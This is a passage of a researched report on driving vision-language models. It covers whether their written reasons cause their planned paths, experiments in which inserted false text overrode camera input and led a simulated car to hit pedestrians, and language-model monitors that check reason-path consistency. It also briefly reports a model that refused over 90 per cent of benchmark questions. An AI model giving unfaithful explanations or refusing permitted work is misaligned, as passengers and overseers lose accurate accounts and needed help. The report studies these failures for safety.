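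The strongest models of late 2026 can steer by what they see. GPT-6 Astra finished Ramabadran and colleagues' cone course, which cannot be finished from general knowledge because only the camera images show where each cone is. But the course had no traffic, no dirt on the lens and no misleading questions. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of a GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 model on road scenes that blanks the image, changes one thing in it or negates the question. We therefore do not know how often these models would fail to recognize a hazard even when they had seen it correctly.

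## Does the model's explanation tell you why the car acts?

He and colleagues altered a driving model's camera input. Researchers can also alter the reason that a model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo writes before it outputs a path. This written reason is one of the main attractions of these models, because a passenger, an engineer or a crash investigator can read it. But it explains the car's behaviour only if it states what produced the path.

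Suppose a car slows beside a stopped bus and its model outputs, "Slow down because someone may step out from behind the bus." The explanation is plausible because a sensible driver would accept it. It is faithful only if the risk of a hidden pedestrian made the car slow. The car might instead have slowed because the vehicle in front was braking, or because it was already losing speed and the model tends to continue recent movement. The explanation would be the same in all three cases, but only a model that responds to the bus would slow for another stopped bus on an otherwise empty road.

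A model's stated reason is faithful if the planned path depends on the reason and the reason depends on the scene. If researchers change the sentence to "The road is clear, keep your speed" without changing the images, the planned path should get longer. If they erase the bus from the video, the sentence should stop mentioning it. A model can fail the first test by describing the bus correctly but planning a path that does not depend on the description. It can fail the second by braking for a bus that appears only in its own text.

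### Editing the reason and keeping the images

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST tested both demands in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a separate study from DashBench. They used four models: ORION, AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 (the released model that an earlier section called Alpamayo 1) and Alpamayo 1.5. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model produce a new path from the edited text and the same images.

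They measured the change with average displacement error. If two paths have T matching points, pᵢ on one and qᵢ on the other, then:

average displacement error = (1/T) × Σ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖

Manalu and colleagues compared two paths from the same model and did not compare the model's path with a human driver's, so a larger number means only that the edit moved the path further.

A model can react to any change of wording, even a harmless one. They therefore subtracted the change that a paraphrase of the same reason caused. They also divided by the change that blanking the cameras caused, because some models' paths shift more easily than others:

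effect of an edit = (change after the edit − change after a paraphrase) / change after blanking the cameras

The table shows this effect for average displacement error, calculated from the published distances. The ORION results come from a different set of drives than the other three.

| Edit to the reason | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 7.4% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
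| Replace it with dots | 8.0% | 17.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.9% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right" | −0.7% | 10.1% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 4.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |

For ORION and AutoVLA, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting ORION's reason moved its path, but changing the stated decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to the content of the text. Changing its stated decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, and 2.1 metres more at the far end. Deleting its reason had almost no extra effect, which suggests that the model can plan nearly the same path from the images and the car's recent motion alone. If so, a correct reason adds little, but a wrong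 one can still change the path.

However, blanking every camera is a drastic change, and it moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.3 metres on average. A car that switched from nudging left to nudging right might shift its path by only a metre or so. An effect of 19.5 per cent therefore shows that the text has some influence, but not whether the car followed the edited text.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

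In a more direct test, Manalu and colleagues took the models' unedited reasons that named a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases on one set of drives and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give. The median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA on the first set and one centimetre apart for Alpamayo 1.5.

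The side on which a path ends can be misleading, though. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason was to nudge left round a rubbish bin that stuck out into the lane. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the stated reason.

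If many of Alpamayo's reasons concern small nudges like this one, the shape of the road will often determine where the path ends, and agreement will move towards half even if the model does what its reasons state. The 7-metre gap between AutoVLA's paths suggests that its reasons mostly concern turns and lane changes, which are easier to detect from the endpoint. The coin-toss result therefore probably exaggerates Alpamayo's inconsistency, but some remained when Yu and colleagues used a better measure. They compared 100 of Alpamayo 1.5's paths with their reasons by hand, taking the road into account and including decisions about speed, and found that 26 of the paths failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre.

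### Erasing the truck

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the reasons follow from the scene by erasing the object each reason named, such as a truck in the lane. They erased between 104 and 164 objects for each of the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA. Their editing software also removed shadows and reflections, and five people rated its results an average of 4.61 out of 5 for realism and clean removal. The researchers discarded scenes where clues remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

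None of the new reasons mentioned the erased object. This is better than many of the black-image results in the previous section, and it shows that these sentences are not just stock phrases about driving. But the path did not always change when the sentence did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same.

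Manalu and colleagues give no count of such mismatches. Their test also starts from objects that the stated reason mentions, so it cannot reveal a cause that the reason omits. If a car slows because the vehicle ahead is braking but its stated reason cites a pedestrian, erasing the pedestrian will remove the word "pedestrian" from the text, and only the unchanged path will reveal the mismatch.

### Agreement without influence

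Four months earlier, Uber's automated-driving researchers (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had published a result in *VLADriveBench* that seems to contradict the KAIST finding on ORION. They ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator, where each scene had a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign as its one critical feature. They compared the speed change the model's text called for with the speed its planner commanded. ORION's text and action agreed 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13 per cent as it approached a stopped car blocking its lane.

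Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the text and got the opposite result. When they gave ORION a text saying that a pedestrian was in the lane and the car should stop, the car drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. Texts about an animal and a red light also made it drive faster. They also took a text that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it throughout another drive. This shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.44 metres, although the text recommended keeping the same speed. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

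The two studies therefore agree that the meaning of ORION's text has little or no influence on its driving. The high agreement score shows only that the text and the driving match. They can match without either depending on the other, because a red light can lead the language model to write "stop" and separately lead the planner to brake. Yu and colleagues also cite another team, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its path shifted 5.3 times as much when the written reason also changed as when it stayed the same. This doesn't establish that the reason affects the path, because a large disturbance could change both.

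Text that has no influence on the driving can still be true, just as a passenger can correctly say that the driver has braked for a light. But nothing in the system ensures that the text matches the car's actions. ORION's text was also often false. With a pedestrian in the lane, 50 to 72 per cent of its texts mentioned things that were not there, compared with 17 to 21 per cent for the Alpamayo models. When its text mentioned a red light close ahead, it gave the right colour only 54 per cent of the time.

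Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. On an empty road, inserting "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, while inserting text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting text about a stationary car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. The agreement score was low partly because Alpamayo began to brake early and its text still called for braking after the vehicle had slowed to a crawl.

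Uber's researchers call Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal, while the KAIST group calls the link between text and action weak. Much of the difference arises because the KAIST group compared each effect with that of losing all camera images, while Uber's researchers compared it with ordinary variation between runs. The Uber test also changed only decisions about speed, whereas the coin-toss result concerns left and right. Alpamayo learned from real roads, so simulated images probably weakened its vision and gave the text more weight, which is why Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. ORION doesn't have this problem because it learned from data made in the same simulator.

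### When the text overrides the cameras

A model whose path depends on its text is easier to understand, but a mistake in the text can then cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in a simulated road and kept inserting text into Alpamayo 1.5 that described the road as clear. The car stopped every time without the false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The exact rates mean little with so few trials, but it makes sense that the text mattered most when the hazard was hard to see.

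The model's own text can do similar damage. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, the car finished the route every time. The hallucinated text did explain the car's behaviour, so an explanation can be faithful even when the action is wrong.

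### Training the reason and the path to agree

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first examined why a model's written reason and its path can fail to match. On 200 driving scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after NVIDIA's reward-based training. Its paths often improved while its written reasons stayed the same or got worse, as one would expect if the model can find a better path without using the reason it writes.

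They then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies, and used its verdicts as an extra reward in training a planner of their own. Pinocchio checks five links:

- the scene and the model's description of it
- the description and the justification for the manoeuvre
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the labels used to train Pinocchio. On a sample of 100 reasons, its labels matched the majority verdict of human judges 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the link.

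The table shows how planners trained on American driving scenes performed on about 20,000 German ones. An answer counts as fully consistent only if all five links hold.

| Training | Average displacement error | Description fits the scene | Path fits the decision | Fully consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying examples only | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
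| Reward for reasons that resemble an expert's | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Rewards for an accurate path and for Pinocchio's verdict | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio improved the links to the path most. Rewarding reasons that resemble an expert's worked better for the link to the scene, where Pinocchio's judgement was weaker. Foutter and colleagues put the loss in path accuracy at about 5 per cent, but the published errors work out to an increase of 3.7 per cent on the German scenes and 3.0 per cent on a second set from the United States, compared with rewarding path accuracy alone.

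The paper also tests whether consistency helps with hazards. Gemini edited 66 scenes to add a hazard such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, then judged the models' responses. The Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded suitably in 31.8 per cent of scenes, compared with 15.4 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Its path and reason both responded, and fitted together, in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. That is five scenes against three, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement. In about three-quarters of the scenes where the Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded suitably, its reason did not properly account for the response.

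Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness because, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model could write perfectly consistent reasons while computing its path another way. ORION's high agreement score is an example of how that can look from outside. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. The direct check would be to edit the retrained planner's reasons and see whether its path changes.

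Reward-based training seems to strengthen the text's influence on the path. Of the two Alpamayo models, only Alpamayo 1.5 had this training, which included rewards for matching reason and path. In the KAIST study, negating the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 18.3 per cent of the blanking effect and Alpamayo-R1's by 3.1 per cent. In the Uber simulator, the text about a pedestrian shortened Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.35 metres and Alpamayo-R1's by 0.04 metres. However, Alpamayo 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger language model, and its agreement on left and right did not improve.

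### Checking each reason while the car drives

If training cannot guarantee consistency, software could compare each reason with its path before the car follows the path. Yu and colleagues collected 150 reasons and their paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from recorded drives, and labelled them by hand. Fifty of the reasons were unusable regardless of the path, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane when it was in the next one. Reasons for keeping to the lane were sound in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for giving way. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so ordinary driving might produce fewer bad reasons.

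In 74 of the 100 cases where the model gave a sound reason, its path followed that reason. Of the 26 paths that didn't, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did.

The monitor has a language model score from 1 to 5 how well the reason fits the path. It works much better when the model also receives the car's distance from the centre of the lane, taken from a detailed map, because a curve in the road no longer looks like a lane change. With this information, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. With only the path's raw coordinates, it caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms. Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run locally, caught 23 with the lane information but raised 16 false alarms.

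The monitor is less precise as a safety alarm. The Opus 5.5 version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. It still did better than a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever the car could reach another road user within two seconds. That rule caught 4 of the unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms. The Opus 5.5 version also flagged 7 of 15 further unsafe paths from hazardous or unusual scenes.

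No such check can catch some dangerous paths. If a model overlooks a pedestrian, writes "Keep speed since the road is clear" and plans to keep its speed, the reason and the path agree. The monitor also received only sound reasons in these tests because people had first removed the unusable third, and no one would do that in a car. Delay is another obstacle, since the goal is to check ten plans a second. The team could not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, because the service they used doesn't report the delay for single queries.

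### What people do with an explanation

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) regard explanations in ordinary language as a promising way for driverless cars to account for decisions that affect passengers. Such explanations can make people feel better informed without making them better able to predict what the car will do, so whether they help depends on which of these is the goal.

*What and When to Explain?*, a study with real vehicles and mixed-reality displays, found that showing passengers what the car perceived raised their ratings of trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort. The ratings rose even when the display gave no reasons for the car's behaviour, so higher ratings are poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

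Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, tested prediction instead. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* introduced CW-Net, which is not a vision-language model. It is built into an existing planner and converts the planner's internal vectors into a fixed list of concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The planner's last stage must choose the path using those concepts, so the explanation on the display helps cause the car's action. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1 per cent.

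The test car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and its safety driver thought the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. In another test, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display indicated that the planner was not. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency brake had stopped the car. The driver then became more cautious around the cyclist.

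These are individual cases on a test track, but in larger online studies using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations also significantly improved non-experts' predictions of what the car would do. There is less evidence that the explanations help drivers take over control. MIT News suggests that a driver with this information could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner, but it does not report a measured improvement.

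The cyclist case also suggests how a wrong explanation could mislead. The driver believed, plausibly but wrongly, that the car was stopping for the cyclist. A language model that wrote "Stopping for the cyclist" would probably have reinforced that belief and given the driver no reason to take more care. This is an inference from one case, and the CW-Net results do not measure how often such a sentence would mislead people. Those results concern explanations that the planner has to use, whereas a driver who reads a sentence from ORION or Alpamayo cannot be sure that the planner used it.

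CW-Net's assurance is limited to a fixed vocabulary. Its developers trained it on 130 million labelled scenes, and the display can explain the planner's actions only in the concepts they chose. Unless a kangaroo or a mattress had its own concept, the display would have to describe it as something else. A language model can name either one in free text, but nothing yet guarantees that the car brakes for the reason the text gives.

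## How do they compare with specialised perception systems?

CW-Net's fixed list of concepts is typical of the systems that already drive cars. A specialised perception system is a set of detectors, trackers and range sensors that engineers build and train for one vehicle task, and it outputs a list of objects with their positions and speeds. These systems measure a scene much better than vision-language models do, but vision-language models can use knowledge that a list of objects does not contain. Few studies test both on the same images, and those that do cover only one or two abilities each.

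### From sensors to brakes

The cars that recorded nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 city drives of 20 seconds each, carried typical equipment. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists six cameras, a lidar with 32 laser beams and five radars. The cameras capture colour and fine detail, such as the state of a traffic light. The lidar measures distance by timing how long each laser pulse takes to return. Light travels 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Radar uses the change in frequency of reflected radio waves to measure how fast an object is approaching.

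In the next step, detection, a neural network draws a box around each object it recognises and gives it a category and a confidence score. The nuScenes labels cover 23 categories, including vehicles, pedestrians, traffic cones and barriers, so a detector trained only on these labels has no kangaroo category.

A tracker then links the boxes from one moment to the next. It usually predicts where each object should be and corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

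new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the sensor is more reliable. If the tracker predicts a cyclist at 20.0 metres, the lidar measures 19.4 metres and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 19.7 metres. One bad measurement therefore has a limited effect, and successive estimates give the cyclist's speed.

Greer and colleagues describe the last two stages, in which a prediction model uses each road user's past movement and the map to forecast where it will go, and a planner then chooses a path. Among the paths that stay within fixed limits, the planner picks the one with the lowest penalty score, which might rise with hard braking or closeness to other road users.

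### Time to collision

Much of this measuring serves one quantity, the time two objects would take to meet if neither changed speed:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

A car 30 metres from a stopped bus and approaching at 10 metres per second will reach it in 3 seconds. If the car's software misjudges the distance as 45 metres, it will calculate 4.5 seconds, which is 1.5 seconds too long.

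At higher speeds, an error of that size can cause a crash. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 28.6 metres to stop. If it brakes as soon as the calculated time to a stationary obstacle falls to 2 seconds, and its distance estimates are correct, it starts braking at 40 metres and stops in time. If it overestimates every distance by half, it starts at 26.7 metres and hits the obstacle at about 19 kilometres per hour.

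A camera can estimate the time to collision without knowing the distance, because an approaching object grows in the image:

time to collision = height in the image / growth in height per second

This follows from the first section's formula h = f × H / Z, since the focal length and the real height cancel out. An object that is 50 pixels tall and 3 seconds away grows by about 17 pixels per second, or 1.7 pixels between frames at ten frames per second. If the second box is one pixel too tall, the estimated time drops from 3 seconds to 1.9. A tracker can smooth out such errors over many frames, but the method still needs precise boxes many times a second, which detectors supply and vision-language models usually don't.

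### Obstacles without a name

A specialised system can avoid an object that it cannot name. A lidar pulse that returns from 30 metres shows that something is there and that the space in front of it is empty. Software can store this in an occupancy grid, which divides the space round the car into small cells and estimates how likely each one is to be occupied. A mattress fills several cells, and the planner can stop or steer round them without identifying it. Cameras can supply such a grid too. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* describes camera-based systems that learn 3D detection, road mapping and occupancy prediction together.

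Grid cells behind a stopped bus stay unknown because no pulse reaches them, and a planner can slow down for unknown cells near its path. But the grid does not record who is likely to be there, so it represents the hidden space behind a bus outside a school the same way as the space behind a lorry on a motorway.

Low objects are also difficult. If the 32 beams of the nuScenes lidar cover about 40 degrees vertically, neighbouring beams are 0.7 metres apart at a distance of 30 metres. A fire hose on the road could lie between two beams until the car is close. Even if the system detects a ridge ten centimetres high, its planner cannot tell from the shape that driving over it could cut off a fire crew's water.

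Open-vocabulary detectors accept names as text instead of learning a fixed list of categories. They compare each name with regions of the image and draw a box where one matches. An engineer can add "fire hose" without retraining the detector, but a person or another model still has to supply the word.

The table gives a rough comparison as of late 2026.

| Point | Specialised system | Vision-language model |
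|---|---|---|
| Distance | Lidar measures it directly | Estimates it from images, often badly without special training |
| Common road users | Reliable boxes for the trained categories | The strongest models rival some camera detectors |
| Unknown objects | Registers an obstacle without naming it | Can name it, but may miss it when it is small |
| Meaning | Only what engineers labelled or programmed | Can interpret a scene, unreliably |
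| Speed | About 0.02 seconds per frame for a camera detector | From 0.1 seconds to several seconds |
| Repeatability | Does not depend on wording | Changes with wording, resolution and number of images |
| Ease of testing | Boxes against labels, one stage at a time | Free text needs a judge |

### Distances on the same roads

Tian and colleagues tested language models against the measurements in nuScenes. A program generated about 3.5 million questions from the 3D labels of 150 drives, using only objects that were fully visible and not too small. The table shows how well six models estimated the distance between two objects and how often they correctly told left from right. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 25 per cent of the true distance.

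| Model | Distances within 25% | Average distance error | Left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7 billion parameters | 13.0% | 30.1 m | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 11 billion | 6.7% | 17.5 m | 51.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 6.4% | 17.3 m | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 13.4% | 33.8 m | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 13.7% | 15.4 m | 53.2% |
| SpatialRGPT | 7.5% | 14.7 m | 50.9% |

On left and right, guessing would score 50 per cent. SpatialRGPT has extra components for spatial questions, and they did not help it here.

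The usual nuScenes test for 3D detectors is much stricter. It accepts a detection only if the predicted centre of the object is within half a metre of the true one on the strictest setting, or four metres on the loosest. The distance between two accepted detections can therefore be wrong by at most eight metres, about half the smallest average error in the table. This comparison favours detectors somewhat because it leaves out the objects they miss.

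Newer models may still judge distances poorly. *From Sight to Foresight* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Waymo driving videos and everyday first-person videos, and scored distances with the ten-tolerance measure that Grange and Glantz used. GPT-6 Astra, at its medium setting, scored 14.0 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash 18.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 23.1. An answer within a quarter of the true distance earns at least half marks on this measure, so at most 28 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's answers were that close. The same model answered 73.8 per cent of the questions about relative motion correctly, so it followed how things moved much better than it judged how far away they were.

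Training closed much of the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, scored 13.3 per cent on distance before training and 57.3 per cent after training on about 30,000 questions with answers taken from measured scenes. With a depth component and a fixed sequence of reasoning steps added, it reached 65.5 per cent. However, the test questions came from the same procedure as the training questions. On an outside test of indoor scenes, the finished model scored 46.4 overall, below the best competitor's 48.4.

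The strongest models did better in *Seeking in Space* (2026), a non-driving test in which models explore a scene by choosing their own views. About 70 per cent of the distance estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Opus were within 25 per cent of the truth. When the researchers supplied a route that showed everything relevant, the figures rose to 89 and 84 per cent. The typical estimate was still about 5 per cent too short, and 20 of the 23 models tended to underestimate. This is the safer error in driving, because a car that estimates a distance of 30 metres as 28.5 brakes slightly early. The two tests differ in their scenes and in how views are chosen, so neither shows how accurately a top model would judge the distance to a pedestrian 40 metres ahead.

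Lidar removes most of the uncertainty about distance when ordinary software does the measuring. In *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (2026), a system that combined lidar with a language model was off by an average of 0.20 metres, compared with 2.05 metres for an earlier method that estimated distance from images. Feeding lidar data directly to the language model is less reliable. *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* (2026) tested models built for lidar on 10,000 questions about 150 nuScenes scenes and found that they often chose the same option whatever the scene contained.

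### Cars and pedestrians in bad conditions

Vision-language models look much stronger at finding objects than at measuring distances. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models and two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4, on 1,126 difficult road images, including scenes with rain, snow, glare and overturned trucks. None of the vision-language models had been trained on this data set.

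Each model had to draw a box round every object. Researchers score a box by its overlap with the correct one:

overlap score = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

If two boxes have the same size and one is shifted sideways by a share s of its width, the score is (1 − s) / (1 + s). A common pass mark of 0.5 allows a shift of a third of the width, and a mark of 0.95 allows less than 3 per cent.

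Google's Gemini 3 had higher precision and recall than both detectors, YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. In natural bad weather and poor light, the best vision-language models' recall was more than 25 per cent higher than YOLOv5's and close to RT-DETRv4's. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, RT-DETRv4 was slightly ahead, at 0.420 against 0.407, because its boxes fitted more tightly. The detectors also did better on images with artificial damage, such as added glare.

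Gemini 3's result depended on a ruler that Zhou and colleagues had drawn along the top and left edges of every image so that the models could read off positions. Without it, Gemini 3's precision at the 0.5 mark fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 beat all the language models on every measure. The answer format may also have reduced the models' accuracy. They had to give positions as fractions with two decimal places, which are steps of 8 pixels in an image 800 pixels wide. Rounding alone can move a box by 4 pixels, enough for a box around a pedestrian 10 pixels wide to be marked wrong. *Qwen-3D* (2026) argues more generally that text coordinates are an unnatural way for a model to report precise positions.

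The study shows that the strongest general models of late 2025 could find ordinary road users in bad conditions about as well as a modern detector, when they were given a ruler and speed was ignored. However, it covers one stage of a specialised system, using a single camera image without lidar, radar or tracking. It also provides little evidence about hazards outside its labels, since the models had to choose one of 11 ordinary categories, such as car, person or traffic cone, and could not report a mattress.

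### Three ways to use language in a driving system

Language models are attractive mainly because they can interpret what a detector only lists. A detector may correctly label a police officer "person", but that label does not convey that the officer's raised hand means stop. Results from Tian and colleagues partly support this distinction. Two of their small models correctly answered 84 per cent of questions that required common sense about a situation, but no model got more than 58 per cent of questions that required combining spatial facts. Some of the correct common-sense answers may have come from language priors.

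In February 2026 Greer and colleagues published three experiments on how to put such knowledge to use. Their results differ sharply.

The first, a hazard alarm, used CLIP, the image-text matching model that Richards also tested. It compared each video frame with descriptions of hazards and of normal driving, and raised an alarm when a hazard description matched better by a set margin. The test used the COOOL clips and a similar amount of ordinary driving. Seven descriptions covered specific hazards, such as animals or road works, and an eighth described a hazard on the road in general terms.

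| Rule for raising an alarm | Hazard clips with an alarm | Normal clips without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any specific description matches | 96% | 34% |
| Any specific description or the general one matches | 99% | 34% |
| The general description and a specific one both match | 92% | 70% |

The alarm was useful as a coarse filter and needed no labelled boxes, but even the best rule gave a false alarm in 30 per cent of normal clips. Greer and colleagues tuned the margins on these clips, so results would probably be worse on new roads. The scores also depended heavily on wording. For road works, changing the pair of descriptions from "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" to "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" cut the combined score from 0.56 to 0.31.

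Performance also varied by hazard. Greer and colleagues measured how long the alarm and the labelled hazard overlapped, as a percentage of the total time covered by either. The overlap was 67 per cent for poor visibility and 53 per cent for animals, but 23 per cent for debris and 4 per cent for emergency scenes. CLIP judges one frame at a time, and a flashing light may be off in that frame. Debris may vanish when the encoder shrinks the image.

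In the second experiment, Greer and colleagues gave a planner vectors that summarised the whole scene, and its performance got worse. The vectors came from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. On Waymo's data, the planner's average displacement error over three seconds rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. Its score from human raters fell from 7.34 to 6.79, with declines in every category of scene, including those with special vehicles and debris. A summary of a scene omits where things are, which is the most important information for planning. Because the experiment added both sets of vectors together, it does not show how much of the decline was due to CLIP.

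In the third experiment, OpenEMMA, an open planner modelled on Waymo's EMMA, received instructions that people had written, such as to pull up at the right-hand kerb just short of a crosswalk. Without instructions, its average error was 6.2 kilometres because a few of its paths were absurd. Instructions prevented most of those failures. After Greer and colleagues removed about twenty extreme scenes, the error was 2.88 metres without instructions, 2.73 with the best instruction for each scene and 2.93 with an average one.

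Instructions mainly prevented disasters, and a typical instruction did not help in ordinary scenes. Even this benefit needs discounting, because the people who wrote the instructions had seen what the car did and wrote what a passenger would have said to cause it. Each instruction therefore contained part of the answer, whereas a language model on the road would have to work out the instruction for itself.

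Other designs combine language and planning with more success. *From Foundation VLM to Versatile Driving VLM* (2026) trained a language model on 3D geometry before driving tasks, and reports that the resulting camera-only planner scored higher than the lidar-based planners TransFuser and WoTE in a test where other road users did not react to the car. General knowledge can also help in unfamiliar scenes. *Qwen-3D* did worse than specialised systems on the kind of 3D scenes those systems had trained on, but clearly beat them at locating objects in new kinds of scene and from new kinds of instruction. Specialised systems can also be hard to transfer to a different car. The camera-based ones in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* had learned the layout of nuScenes' six cameras so closely that they could not run on a car with eight.

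### Driverless cars and emergency crews

Deployed driverless cars do have trouble with unusual scenes. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

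In late May, a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building, according to Texas media reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Leong (2026) writes in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that emergency leaders in San Francisco and Austin told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding", with cars freezing on active roads.

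The cause is not public. NHTSA names no company, incident or technical fault in the letter, and a failure "to recognize and respond" could happen in several ways. The detector might miss a flare. The software might detect a fire engine but not work out that the car must clear the way. Or it might get both right and still stop in the lane because the planner finds no path that its rules allow. Any of these could leave a car stopped in front of a fire engine, and better recognition would not fix the last one.

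The letter is therefore good evidence that complete driving systems handle emergency scenes badly, but only partial evidence that their perception is at fault. It contains no count of incidents or miles, so it gives no failure rate. It also doesn't show that a language model would solve the problem. Waymo says its own system includes one, and Greer and colleagues' CLIP alarm performed worst on emergency scenes.

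### Speed, repeatability and testing

Detectors are clearly faster. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) timed a small YOLOv8 detector at about 0.018 seconds per frame, many times faster than the language models compared in an earlier section. But small detectors make crude mistakes. An even smaller version missed a distant pedestrian and mistook a fire hydrant for a pedestrian and a rock for a car.

The performance of vision-language models is also harder to measure. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tested more than 25 of them on over 2,600 driving scenarios and found that their scores shifted with image resolution, the number of images and how the images were presented. Scores varied more for GPT models (standard deviation 0.082) than for Qwen models (0.032). The researchers excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro because it refused to answer more than 90 per cent of the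 time, a failure that could cause harm in a moving car.

Engineers can test a detector by comparing its boxes with labels and counting misses by category, distance and weather. They can then test the tracker or planner separately, which makes a failure on the road easier to trace. Free text is harder to score, as the COOOL naming task showed. Developers can make scoring easier by requiring a fixed format, as Zhou and colleagues did, but the model then can't report something unexpected. A detector's score on 23 categories, however high, does not measure its performance on any others.

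### Giving a language model the measurements

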